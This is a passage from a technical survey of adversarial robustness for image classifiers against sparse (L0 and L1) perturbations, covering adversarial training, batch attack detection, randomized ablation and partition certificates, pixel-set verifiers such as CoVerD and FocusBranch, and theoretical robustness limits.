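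| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 55.8% | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.3% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 0.76 |

Fast-EG-l1 trains in about a quarter of the time, but its robust accuracy is 5.5 points lower. The L1-APGD model here is 4.5 points less robust than the one Croce and Hein trained, so differences of a few points between papers may reflect the training set-up rather than the attack.

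### Training against L0 attacks

Zhong and Liu used 20 steps of Sparse-PGD to train models against changed pixels. For each batch, they picked the projected or the unprojected gradient at random. They also randomised the mask scores after the mask had stayed unchanged for ten steps instead of three, because a short run leaves room for few restarts. The training budget was again larger than the test budget, with CIFAR-10 models trained at 120 pixels and tested at 20.

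They trained one CIFAR-10 model plainly and another with TRADES, a loss that rewards correct answers on unaltered images and similar outputs on perturbed ones. The plainly trained model scored 84.5% on unaltered images and 36.2% under Sparse-AutoAttack, while the TRADES model scored 89.8% and 61.7%. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, a plainly trained model scored 86.2% on unaltered images and 61.2% with 200 changed pixels. On photographs of traffic signs, another scored 85.4% with 600 changed pixels, compared with 0.3% for a standard model.

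Zhong and Liu's own experiments with patches show that some of these figures are much too high. They attacked the same models with small square patches at positions chosen by the attacker. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel budget allows them. Two 10 × 10 patches likewise fit within 200 pixels.

| Model | Scattered pixels | Patches within the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (two 3 × 3) |
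| ImageNet subset, plain | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (two 10 × 10) |
| ImageNet subset, plain | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 14.6% (one 14 × 14) |

On the 500 ImageNet pictures tested, the model's true robustness to 200 changed pixels is therefore at most 10.0%. Sparse-AutoAttack missed most of the perturbations that work, presumably because it rarely changes pixels that are all side by side.

The patches lie well inside the training budget, which was 1,200 pixels for the ImageNet model. The model had learned to resist scattered changes but not every change within that budget, much like the L1 models that resisted only sparse changes. Zhong and Liu instead treat the patch results as evidence that trained models do poorly on unfamiliar types of perturbation. Training on patches raised accuracy to 72.3% against two 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% against two 10 × 10 patches on the ImageNet subset.

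### Why one-step L0 training fails

Cutting Sparse-PGD from 20 steps to one reduces the plain CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0%, and the TRADES model's from 61.7% to 31.0%. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) investigated why in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*. They first tried eight existing methods for making adversarial training faster or more stable, most of them designed for dense perturbations. Seven left robust accuracy at 14.1% or lower, and the eighth, NuAT, reached 51.9%.

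With dense perturbations, catastrophic overfitting comes from perturbations of the wrong size: the model resists the full one-step perturbation but may fail on a weaker version of it. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also happens with L0 perturbations by scaling down one-step ones. For a model trained at 20 pixels, accuracy was 90.4% at full strength, 88.0% at 60% strength and 69.1% at 20% strength. None of these lowered accuracy nearly as much as Sparse-AutoAttack, which reduced it to 0.0%.

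The attack used in one-step training picked the wrong pixels, almost none of which were among those Sparse-AutoAttack perturbed. A larger training budget makes some overlap more likely, but it also makes one-step training unstable. When Zhong and colleagues raised the budget from 20 to 120 pixels, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 32.5%, and robust accuracy was still 0.0%.

They attribute the instability to a rugged loss. Write L_ε for the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, and δ₁ and δ₂ for the worst perturbations at weights θ₁ and θ₂. Under standard smoothness assumptions, they prove that

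$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+c\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4\ell ,$$

where A, c and ℓ depend on how smooth the model is. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right vanishes, but the others need not. A tiny change in the weights can make a different set of pixels the most damaging one, and the gradient that guides training can then jump.

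Two perturbations within an L0 budget of 120 pixels, or 360 channel values, can differ in 720 values by up to 1 each, so the L2 distance between them can reach √720, or about 26.8. The corresponding maximum is about 6.9 for a typical L1 training budget of 24, 3.5 for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 1 for an L2 budget of 0.5.

This calculation explains less than it seems to, because the L0 budget is much larger. An L1 budget of 360 would also allow a distance of 26.8, and so would a p-th-power sum of 360 at any exponent in between. If only one pixel can change, the maximum distance is about 2.4, which is below the L1 figure. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that the loss curved more sharply for a one-pixel L0 budget than for the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The L0 models were the only ones in that comparison that had overfitted catastrophically,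 so some of the ruggedness in their loss may be a result of failed training rather than its cause.

The remedy worked regardless. It has two main parts:

- A trade-off loss combines the loss on unaltered pictures with the loss on perturbed ones.
- Soft labels replace a target of 100% "cat" with a mixture based on the model's own earlier predictions.

In one-step training, a simple trade-off loss reached 2.6% robust accuracy. Adding soft labels raised this to 30.3%. The best combination, Fast-LS-l0, uses the TRADES loss and soft labels, adds random noise to extra pixels, and reached 63.0%, slightly more than the original 20-step TRADES model. The table compares Fast-LS-l0 with 20-step training that uses the same additions.

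| Test set and budget | Training | Unaltered | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | One step | 82.5% | 63.0% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 20 steps | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5.4 |
| ImageNet subset, 200 pixels | One step | 82.4% | 72.4% | 44 |
| ImageNet subset, 200 pixels | 20 steps | 82.4% | 77.8% | 360 |

The attacks used to measure these robust accuracies search for scattered pixels. The earlier ImageNet model did very badly against patches, so these accuracies could also be far too high, though the time savings are more reliable.

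### Robustness to one norm under another

Models trained against dense perturbations gain little protection against sparse ones. The table combines Croce and Hein's L1 tests with Zhong and Liu's L0 tests on CIFAR-10. The two columns mostly cover different models, and the L1 column leaves out one model with severe gradient masking.

| Trained against | Robust accuracy, L1 budget 12 | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
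|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.9–15.1% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 | 24.0–31.0% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 | 60.3% | 16.8–16.9% |

A standard network has 0.0% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, so every kind of training helps somewhat. But the L-infinity row is hard to reconcile with Duhme and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

L1 training transfers best to L0 attacks, probably because, as Zhong and Liu suggest, L1 attacks tend to find sparse perturbations. But turning 20 black pixels white is an L1 change of 60, five times the budget used in L1 training. Even if each channel value moved by only 0.5, the total would be 30. The drop from 60% to 17% therefore reflects both a larger attack and a different norm, and these tests don't separate the two effects.

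### Training for several norms at once

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget could train against several. Chen and colleagues reported in 2017 that training on L1 and L2 examples together made networks more resilient. Tramèr and Boneh studied the idea more systematically, using two strategies. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each picture and trains on the most damaging result, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the results.

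They also proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class, and d weak features each follow a bell curve whose mean is η times the class, with η proportional to 1/√d. Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.03, and a classifier uses only the strong feature. Changing every feature by 0.06 won't reverse the strong feature's sign, but an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip it from 1 to −1.

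Alternatively, the classifier can add up the weak features, whose sum averages 300 for the positive class. The same L1 attacker can shift that sum by only 2, but an L-infinity attacker who lowers every weak feature by 0.06 moves the average to −300. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, with an L-infinity budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

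Real images don't necessarily work like this, and the measured loss of accuracy was usually smaller. On CIFAR-10 and in most other tests, training for several kinds of attack added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training for each one separately. The loss was much larger on MNIST, where a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks had only 52% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients, partly because of gradient masking.

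An attacker might also mix norms, for instance by spending half of an L1 budget and half of an L-infinity budget on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, against a linear classifier, this is no more effective than choosing the better of the two attacks for each image. In their experiments with CIFAR-10 networks, mixing likewise gained little or nothing.

Croce and Hein later tested three CIFAR-10 models that other groups had trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Their robust accuracies at an L1 budget of 12 were 46.5%, 46.8% and 51.9%, which is 8 to 14 points below the model trained on L1 alone. The training methods also differed, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much adding the other norms reduces L1 robustness. Before L1-APGD, training on several norms had given better L1 robustness than training on L1 alone. This fits Jiang and colleagues' account, since L2 and L-infinity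 attacks would have supplied the dense perturbations that the L1 attack missed.

These training experiments all use exponents of 0, 1, 2 or infinity, but they also give upper bounds on robustness for exponents between 0 and 1. A change to 20 colour pixels has a p-th-power sum of at most 60, so the L1-trained models in the table are at most about 17% robust to a budget of 60 at any such exponent. By the same reasoning, the patch test limits the TRADES model to 46.7% at a budget of 54. Neither result gives a lower bound or shows whether training directly on fractional budgets would be stable.

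### Detecting attacks in batches

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect attacks. Most detectors judge one picture at a time, but *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming pictures with a reference set of clean ones to test whether both could come from the same source. An alarm can trigger other defences or a human check, but it doesn't identify which pictures are adversarial.

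The test uses the classifier's internal features, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a label. One statistic compares how widely the features spread. For a batch of pictures, the spread is

$$V=1-\text{average similarity between pairs},$$

where the similarity is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the clean set and 0.5 in the incoming batch, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the statistic is their squared difference, 0.04. A second statistic adds random noise to each picture several times and measures how the features respond. Adversarial pictures often lie near a boundary between labels, where small changes can have larger effects.

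USAD combines the two statistics and sets its threshold by repeatedly mixing the clean and incoming pictures, splitting them at random and recalculating the combined statistic. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to about 5%. The procedure does not depend on how many pixels the attacker changes, so it can in principle detect sparse attacks as well as dense ones.

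Zhou and colleagues also ran L0 and L1 attacks, but their most detailed tests use dense perturbations. In the main comparisons, attackers try to fool only the classifier. In a separate test, the attacker also knows the detector and can raise the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's statistic low. The table shows how often each test detected batches of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

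| Detector | Pictures in batch | Attacker ignores detector | Attacker targets detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread only | 10 | 100% | 18.6% |
| Response to noise only | 10 | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| USAD | 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| USAD | 20 | 100% | 99.8% |
| USAD | 30 | 100% | 100% |

The spread statistic detects attacks perfectly until the attacker takes it into account, after which it is nearly useless. A high detection rate for Sparse-PGD or L1-APGD would therefore be weak evidence that the detector works if those attacks weren't adapted to evade it. The results for dense attacks don't show whether a sparse attacker could evade the detector, because a sparse attacker has far fewer values to adjust but can change each of them much more.

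Attackers can also hide among ordinary users. In batches of 50 pictures, USAD detected the basic attack every time when at least 60% of the pictures were adversarial. The detection rate fell to 90% when 40% were adversarial and to 35% when 20% were. It raised a false alarm on 3.8% of clean batches. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can send a single altered picture, which a batch test is unlikely to detect.

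## Proofs of robustness to a limited number of changed pixels

Zhong and Liu's patch tests showed that attacks with scattered pixels can badly overstate a model's robustness. A proof rules out such overestimates, and researchers can get one for L0 budgets in two ways. They can build a classifier that takes a vote over many partial views of a picture, so that a few changed pixels affect only some of the votes. Or they can take an ordinary network and check every set of pixels that the attacker might choose.

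### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapted smoothing to L0 budgets by hiding pixels instead of adding noise. To classify a picture with d pixels, their method does the following:

1. Choose m pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Let a neural network label what is left.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the label with the most votes.

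Training uses partial pictures of the same kind. Each brightness s enters the network as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which lets the network distinguish it from a black one.

A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the m that stay visible. Suppose the attacker changes k pixels. There are C(d, m) ways to choose the visible pixels, where C(d, m) is the number of sets of m pixels out of d, and C(d − k, m) of them avoid every changed pixel. The share of votes that the attacker can influence is therefore

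$$\Delta \;=\; 1-\frac{\binom{d-k}{m}}{\binom{d}{m}} .$$

In all the other votes, the network sees exactly what it saw before the attack and gives the same label. No label can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote. If the winning label's share is p and

$$p-\Delta>\tfrac12 ,$$

it still has a majority after any attack on k pixels.

For an MNIST digit, d is 784. With 45 visible pixels and 8 changed ones, the probability of missing all the changed pixels is

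$$\frac{739}{784}\cdot\frac{738}{783}\cdots\frac{732}{777}\approx 0.622 .$$

The attacker can influence 37.8% of the votes, so the certificate requires a winning share above 87.8%. The required share rises to 94.8% for 10 changed pixels and 98.0% for 11. At 12, the attacker can influence more than half of the votes, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

In practice, the votes are sampled rather than all counted. Levine and Feizi drew 1,000 random selections to find the winning label and another 10,000 to estimate its share, and used a lower limit on the share that holds with 95% confidence. Each certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, with up to a 5% chance of error, rather than a strict proof.

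A larger m shows the network more pixels, which makes it more accurate but also makes a changed pixel more likely to be visible. The table gives Levine and Feizi's MNIST results for several values of m. The median counts misclassified pictures as having no certificate. The last column follows from the formula and is the largest budget that a unanimous vote could certify.

| Visible pixels | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Median certified pixels | Largest possible certificate |
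|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 75 | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With 20 visible pixels, the votes are too divided for the guarantee to come close to its limit of 26 changed pixels. With 75, the guarantee for the median digit reaches the limit for that setting, so a better network could not raise the median.

On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate was 7 pixels, with 78.3% accuracy on unaltered images compared with 93.0% for an unprotected network. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels, with 61.0% accuracy compared with about 76%. The ImageNet median is low mainly because the classifier mislabels many unaltered images. Among images certified for the correct label, the median was 33 pixels, and the formula allows at most 34 with the 1,000 visible pixels used.

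A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values instead of hiding them. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference between the methods to the information lost when random values replace pixels, since the network can't tell which pixels are genuine. In an idealised calculation for ImageNet-sized images, hiding pixels left the network with more than twice as much information about the original as replacing them did, when both methods certified one changed value at the same vote share.

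### Counting the votes more carefully

The condition p − Δ > 1/2 allows for the worst case, in which all the votes against the winner go to a single rival. If the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the condition guarantees robustness only for Δ below 10%. But the attacker has to lower the winner's share and raise the runner-up's until they meet, which takes a Δ of 20%. Levine and Feizi had also proved a condition that compares these two shares, but they used the simpler one in their experiments because estimating every label's share at once adds statistical error.

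*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a better way to estimate all the vote shares together. It also extends the certificate to classifiers that return several labels, where the correct label only has to stay on the list. For example, suppose the correct label has 60% of the votes, its rivals have 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and an attacker can influence 25% of the votes. The correct label could lose first place, because it could fall to 35% while the runner-up rises to 45%. But it would stay in the top three. To push it out, three rivals would each have to reach 35%, or 105% in total, and the three strongest start with 35% between them and can gain at most 25 points.

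The table shows certified accuracy on 500 pictures from each test set. The last row converts an L2 guarantee into a pixel count.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ablation certificate | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, top label | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, top three | 88.6% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 69.2% |
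| Converted from L2, top label | 11.8% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |

The gain for the top label comes from the better estimates, and the new theorem made a negligible difference there. However, Jia and colleagues also proved that the bound for a single label is tight, so getting a larger certificate from ablation requires some knowledge of the network beyond its vote shares.

The converted L2 guarantees do badly because fully changing five colour pixels can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of √15, or about 3.9, and an L2 proof must also cover every dense perturbation of that size.

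### Feature partition aggregation

Random selections overlap, so one changed pixel can affect many votes. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) avoids this by dividing the pixels into fixed groups that don't overlap and training a separate small model on each group. A changed pixel then affects at most one vote.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose 70 of 115 models vote for "cat", 43 for "dog" and 2 for other labels. Each changed pixel can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap of 27 by two. After 13 changes, "cat" still leads by at least 57 to 56. The guarantee is exact because it doesn't rely on sampling.

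With 115 groups, each model receives only 8 or 9 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, spaced regularly across the image, so it is surprising that such models can classify anything. A run-off makes better use of their votes because every model chooses between the two leading labels, including models that first chose a third. This raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

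| Data | Partition: median certificate | Partition: accuracy | Ablation: median certificate | Ablation: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 10 pixels | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 87.2% | 10 pixels | 93.1% |
| Weather | 4 fields | 76.1% | 1 field | 75.2% |
| Ames house prices | 3 fields | 65.5% | 1 field | 67.2% |

The ablation columns use Jia and colleagues' improved certificate. On MNIST, accuracy is almost six points lower with the larger certificate. With fewer models, partitioning matched ablation's median of 10 pixels and was more accurate, at 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10. Partitioning also certifies a CIFAR-10 picture in about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation.

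The last two rows are for tabular datasets. A temperature forecast counts as correct if it is within 3°C, and a house price prediction if it is within 15%. Partitioning's small models can be decision trees, which usually do well on tabular data, whereas the ablation baseline used linear models. Decision trees don't account for all of partitioning's advantage, because it still had better medians when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models.

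The guarantee also covers altered training data, which ablation certificates do not. If an attacker controls one sensor in a network, every record from that sensor may be false, both in training and in use. But only one model relies on that sensor, so the attacker controls only one vote.

In 2022, Levine and Feizi also described a deterministic form of ablation, which is somewhat weaker than the random version but much faster.

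### Checking an ordinary network

Voting changes the classifier and usually makes it less accurate. Exact verification instead checks whether a given network is robust on a given image. For one fixed set of pixels, standard methods apply. The verifier lets those pixels take any valid value, keeps the rest fixed, and calculates a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If these ranges guarantee that the correct label scores higher than every other label, no change to those pixels can cause an error. The ranges may include values that the units can't reach, so a failed check doesn't mean that an attack exists. Mixed-integer programming, which is slower, can then determine exactly whether one does.

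Checking every set of pixels becomes impractical as the sets get larger, because there are too many of them. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, 80 million sets of three and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Checking all the sets of five would take 77 years at one millisecond per set.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented a way around this, called Calzone, at the programming-languages conference SPLASH (2023). If a network withstands every change to a set of 50 pixels, it also withstands every change to any five of them, and a set of 50 contains about 2.1 million sets of five. The verifier therefore needs a collection of large sets that together contain every set of five, called a covering design. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} contain all six pairs of four pixels. Covering every set of five pixels in the whole picture takes at least 1.15 million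 sets of 50.

Larger sets mean fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail because it allows every pixel in the set to change at once. Calzone tests random sets of different sizes, estimates how often the check succeeds and how long it takes, and picks the sizes with the lowest expected total time. When a set fails, Calzone covers it with smaller sets and tries again. If a set of five pixels still fails, it uses mixed-integer programming. Calzone works for up to five changed pixels, typically taking minutes but hours in the hardest cases.

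Its successor, CoVerD, comes from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). It allows sets of different sizes within one covering, which gives it more coverings to choose from. Building every covering to compare them would take too much computation, so CoVerD predicts how the set sizes will be distributed and builds only the most promising covering. It may still need about a million checks for a single image.

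### Tighter bounds from the convex hull

Calzone and CoVerD's checks are stricter than necessary because, to cover attacks on five pixels, they test what happens when all 50 pixels in a set change together. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this extra strictness in 2025 with a bound that matches the convex hull of the L0 set.

Suppose again that the score is linear, and that four pixels can lower the correct label's lead by 5, 3, 2 and 1 points. If an attacker can change two of them, the old check still adds all four effects and gets 11, while the new one adds only the two largest and gets 8. When the lead is 9, only the new check proves that the attacker can't change the predicted label.

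The new bound is exact for a linear function. In a network, the verifier must replace each nonlinear unit with straight lines above and below it, and the errors build up over the layers. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied the bound to whole pictures with one changed pixel. It proved robustness for 94 of the 97 robust pictures on a fully connected MNIST network, but for none of 94 on a larger convolutional network and none on the Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

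The bound works much better inside CoVerD, where each check covers at most 200 pixels. On the hardest benchmarks, it sped up CoVerD by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with an average of about 3. Those runs used eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image.

### FocusBranch: splitting by changed pixel

The verifiers described so far always begin with sets that contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, can also begin with the whole image and split the problem according to which pixels the attacker changes.

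In the four-pixel example, suppose the lead is only 7.5. The bound of 8 for the whole picture is then too weak to prove robustness, so FocusBranch considers one pixel at a time and assumes that the attacker changes it. If that pixel is the one worth 1 point, the worst total is 5 + 1 = 6, which is safe. If it is the one worth 2 points, the worst total is 5 + 2 = 7, which is also safe. This proves that every pair including either of these pixels is harmless. Only the pair worth 5 and 3 points remains, and it does cause an error here. In a network, FocusBranch would split further or call the exact solver.

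If the single-pixel step rules out 700 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, only sets drawn entirely from the other 84 remain to check. This reduces the number of five-pixel sets from 2.4 trillion to 31 million.

FocusBranch can also use covering designs, and it samples a few cases first to predict which approach will be faster for each picture. On one MNIST network with a budget of five pixels, it verified 61 of 70 pictures, compared with 56 using only covering designs and 49 using only the pixel-by-pixel split.

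Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per picture, or an hour for the largest network. They skipped pictures with a known successful attack, which they found with σ-zero for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table covers six of the networks. "Not broken" is the number of pictures that survived the known attacks, and "CoVerD+" is CoVerD with the convex-hull bound. The times are averages over the pictures that FocusBranch verified.

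| Network | Units | Pixels | Pictures | Not broken | Proved, FocusBranch | Proved, CoVerD+ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, L0 training | 384 | 5 | 100 | 73 | 70 | 37 | 5 |
| | | 6 | 100 | 61 | 49 | 19 | 54 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 3 | 100 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 5 |
| | | 5 | 100 | 68 | 47 | 9 | 192 |
| | | 6 | 100 | 59 | 13 | 2 | 401 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 5 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 64 | 49 |
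| | | 6 | 100 | 62 | 55 | 36 | 131 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 5 | 100 | 54 | 32 | 6 | 305 |
| | | 6 | 100 | 47 | 4 | 0 | 602 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 793 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 302 |

Across all five-pixel tests, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 pictures, CoVerD+ verified 375, and plain CoVerD verified 100. The 30-minute limit put the older tools at a disadvantage, since their developers had tested them with five hours per picture. On convolutional networks, much of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many cases at once on a graphics processor, rather than from the new way of splitting them.

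These networks are tiny by current standards, and verification gets harder with more changed pixels as well as more units. An attacker who can change three colour pixels controls nine values, which made the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network so loose that the verifier relied heavily on the exact solver.

### How far apart proofs and attacks are

The FocusBranch table gives an upper and a lower bound for each network's robustness on the same pictures. At three pixels, the two bounds coincide for all 11 networks tested on 100 pictures, because FocusBranch verified every picture that the attack failed to break. The true robustness of the 1,000-unit network on its 100 pictures is therefore exactly 91%. At five pixels it lies between 47% and 68%, and at six between 13% and 59%. The gap widens because the search grows rapidly with the number of pixels. Across all networks tested at six pixels, FocusBranch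 verified only 367 of 646 pictures, and the rest may or may not be robust.

For voting classifiers, the best comparison is Levine and Feizi's own test on MNIST. They ran the Pointwise Attack on 275 digits, and it had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool their ablation classifier, almost four times the median certificate of 8. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, which is older than Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD. The same attack needed 9 pixels on an unprotected network and 22 on the best earlier defence. Levine and Feizi present the similarity between 8 and 9 as a sign that the certificate is tight, but the 9 is for the unprotected network.

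On CIFAR-10, proofs and attacks mostly cover different models, but the budgets are close enough for a useful comparison:

| CIFAR-10 model | Pixels | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | – | 5.7% |
| Randomized ablation | 5 | 63.6% | – |
| L1 training (Croce and colleagues) | 24 | – | 19.0% |
| Randomized ablation | 24 | 37.3% | – |
| Feature partition, 180 groups | 24 | 41.6% | – |
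| Sparse-PGD training with TRADES | 20 | – | 46.7% |
| 20-step training with soft labels | 20 | – | 65.5% |

Feature partition aggregation is provably more robust at 24 pixels than the L1-trained model can be. Its guarantee at 24 pixels also holds at 20, where it is only five points below the most that the TRADES model could achieve. The 65.5% in the last row comes only from scattered-pixel attacks and may be too high. The main argument for the trained models is their accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is 82% to 90%, compared with 62.4% for partitioning with 115 groups.

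Specialised methods can prove more against patches than these general ones. The 41.6% applies to 24 pixels in any arrangement. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared it with one patch defence that certified 72.7% of pictures against the most favourable 24-pixel rectangle, but none against the least favourable.

### What any classifier could achieve

Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because no classifier can withstand an unlimited number of changes. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani studied how many changes a classifier can withstand when the data come from a Gaussian mixture, a model in which each class follows a bell curve in every coordinate.

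Suppose a record has 10,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. Each coordinate alone is weak evidence of the class, but their sum has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change a coordinate by any amount can reverse this sign by changing only one.

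Truncation prevents this by discarding the k largest and k smallest values before the classifier adds up the rest. An altered value is then either discarded or lies within the normal range of roughly −4 to 4. Each change can shift the truncated sum by at most about 8, so five changes can shift it by at most about 40, which raises the error rate from 2.3% to about 5.5% in the worst case.

With enough changes, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, so that no classifier does better than guessing. The bell curves for +0.02 and −0.02 overlap so much that changing each coordinate with a probability of about 0.8% gives both classes the same distribution, halfway between the two. That takes 80 changes on average and rarely more than 110. In this model, the number of changes a classifier can tolerate grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 100 here.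 Pixel values in real pictures aren't independent and don't follow bell curves, so the calculation doesn't give a limit for CIFAR-10.

Pal and colleagues (2024) looked at data concentrated in small regions of the input space. Concentration matters for robustness because large regions can't stay far apart. If a classifier withstands k changed pixels on two pictures from different classes, those pictures must differ in more than 2k pixels, since otherwise an attacker could turn both into the same picture. But by a standard inequality from probability theory, two classes of 784-pixel pictures that each fill 1% of the space must contain a pair, one from each class, that differ in at most 85 pixels. For a classifier to withstand 100 changed pixels everywhere on both classes, at least one class has to fill less than one part in 100 billion of the space. Handwritten digits probably fill far less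 than that, so volume alone doesn't rule out large certificates.

Individual pairs of digits can set a tighter limit on robustness. Goodfellow's 3 and 7 differ in only 63 pixels. Changing 32 of those pixels in one digit and the remaining 31 in the other turns both into the same image, so no classifier can label both digits correctly and withstand 32 changed pixels on each.

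## Proofs of robustness under L1 and fractional budgets

A guarantee against 13 changed pixels does not cover a picture in which every pixel is slightly brighter. L1 and fractional budgets allow both kinds of change. The main guarantees for these budgets also come from smoothing, but here smoothing has to blur each pixel's value instead of only hiding some pixels.

### Adding noise to every value

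The simplest version adds random noise to every channel value, labels the noisy picture with a network, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. A picture and a slightly altered copy produce overlapping sets of noisy pictures, so the label counts for the two can't differ much.

The size of the guarantee depends on how fast the vote shares can change. Suppose that each label's share changes by at most c for every unit of L1 distance. Mathematicians call such a function c-Lipschitz. If the winner leads the runner-up by a gap G, the winner can lose c per unit and the runner-up can gain c per unit, so the label stays the same up to a distance of

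$$\frac{G}{2c}.$$

The noise determines c, regardless of the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), an overview of provably robust networks, describes the same property for Gaussian noise, the usual choice for L2 budgets. Once the vote shares are suitably rescaled, their rate of change depends only on the noise level.

For L1 budgets, Teng and colleagues proved a guarantee with Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, obtained better results with uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between −λ and λ. If the winner's share of the vote is ρ, the guaranteed L1 distances are

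$$\text{Laplace: } b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)},\qquad \text{uniform: } \lambda\,(2\rho-1),$$

where b sets the width of the Laplace noise. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a winning share of 80%, this gives 0.65 for Laplace noise and 1.04 for uniform noise. Laplace noise gives the larger guarantee only when the winner has more than about 94% of the votes. At an L1 distance of 2, uniform noise certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images and 42% of ImageNet images, compared with 16% and 26% for Laplace noise.

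These guarantees are statistical because Yang and colleagues estimated the winning class's share of the votes from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Their certificates hold with 99.9% probability. As in the original ablation certificate, they assumed that a single other class had all the remaining votes, so a winning class with less than half the votes gets no certificate.

### Showing the network only a bin

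Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, replaced the added noise with a random division of the brightness scale, which they call splitting noise. For each channel value, the method does the following:

1. Pick an offset s at random between 0 and a fixed width Λ.
2. Place dividers at s, s + Λ, s + 2Λ and so on, which cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins.
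3. Tell the network which bin the value falls into, and nothing else about it.

With Λ = 0.4 and s = 0.3, the dividers are at 0.3 and 0.7. Pixels at 0.5 and 0.6 both fall into the bin from 0.3 to 0.7, so the network can't distinguish them. With a different offset, a divider might fall between them.

The dividers are Λ apart and their position is random, so one of them separates two values that differ by δ with probability

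$$\min(\delta/\Lambda,\;1).$$

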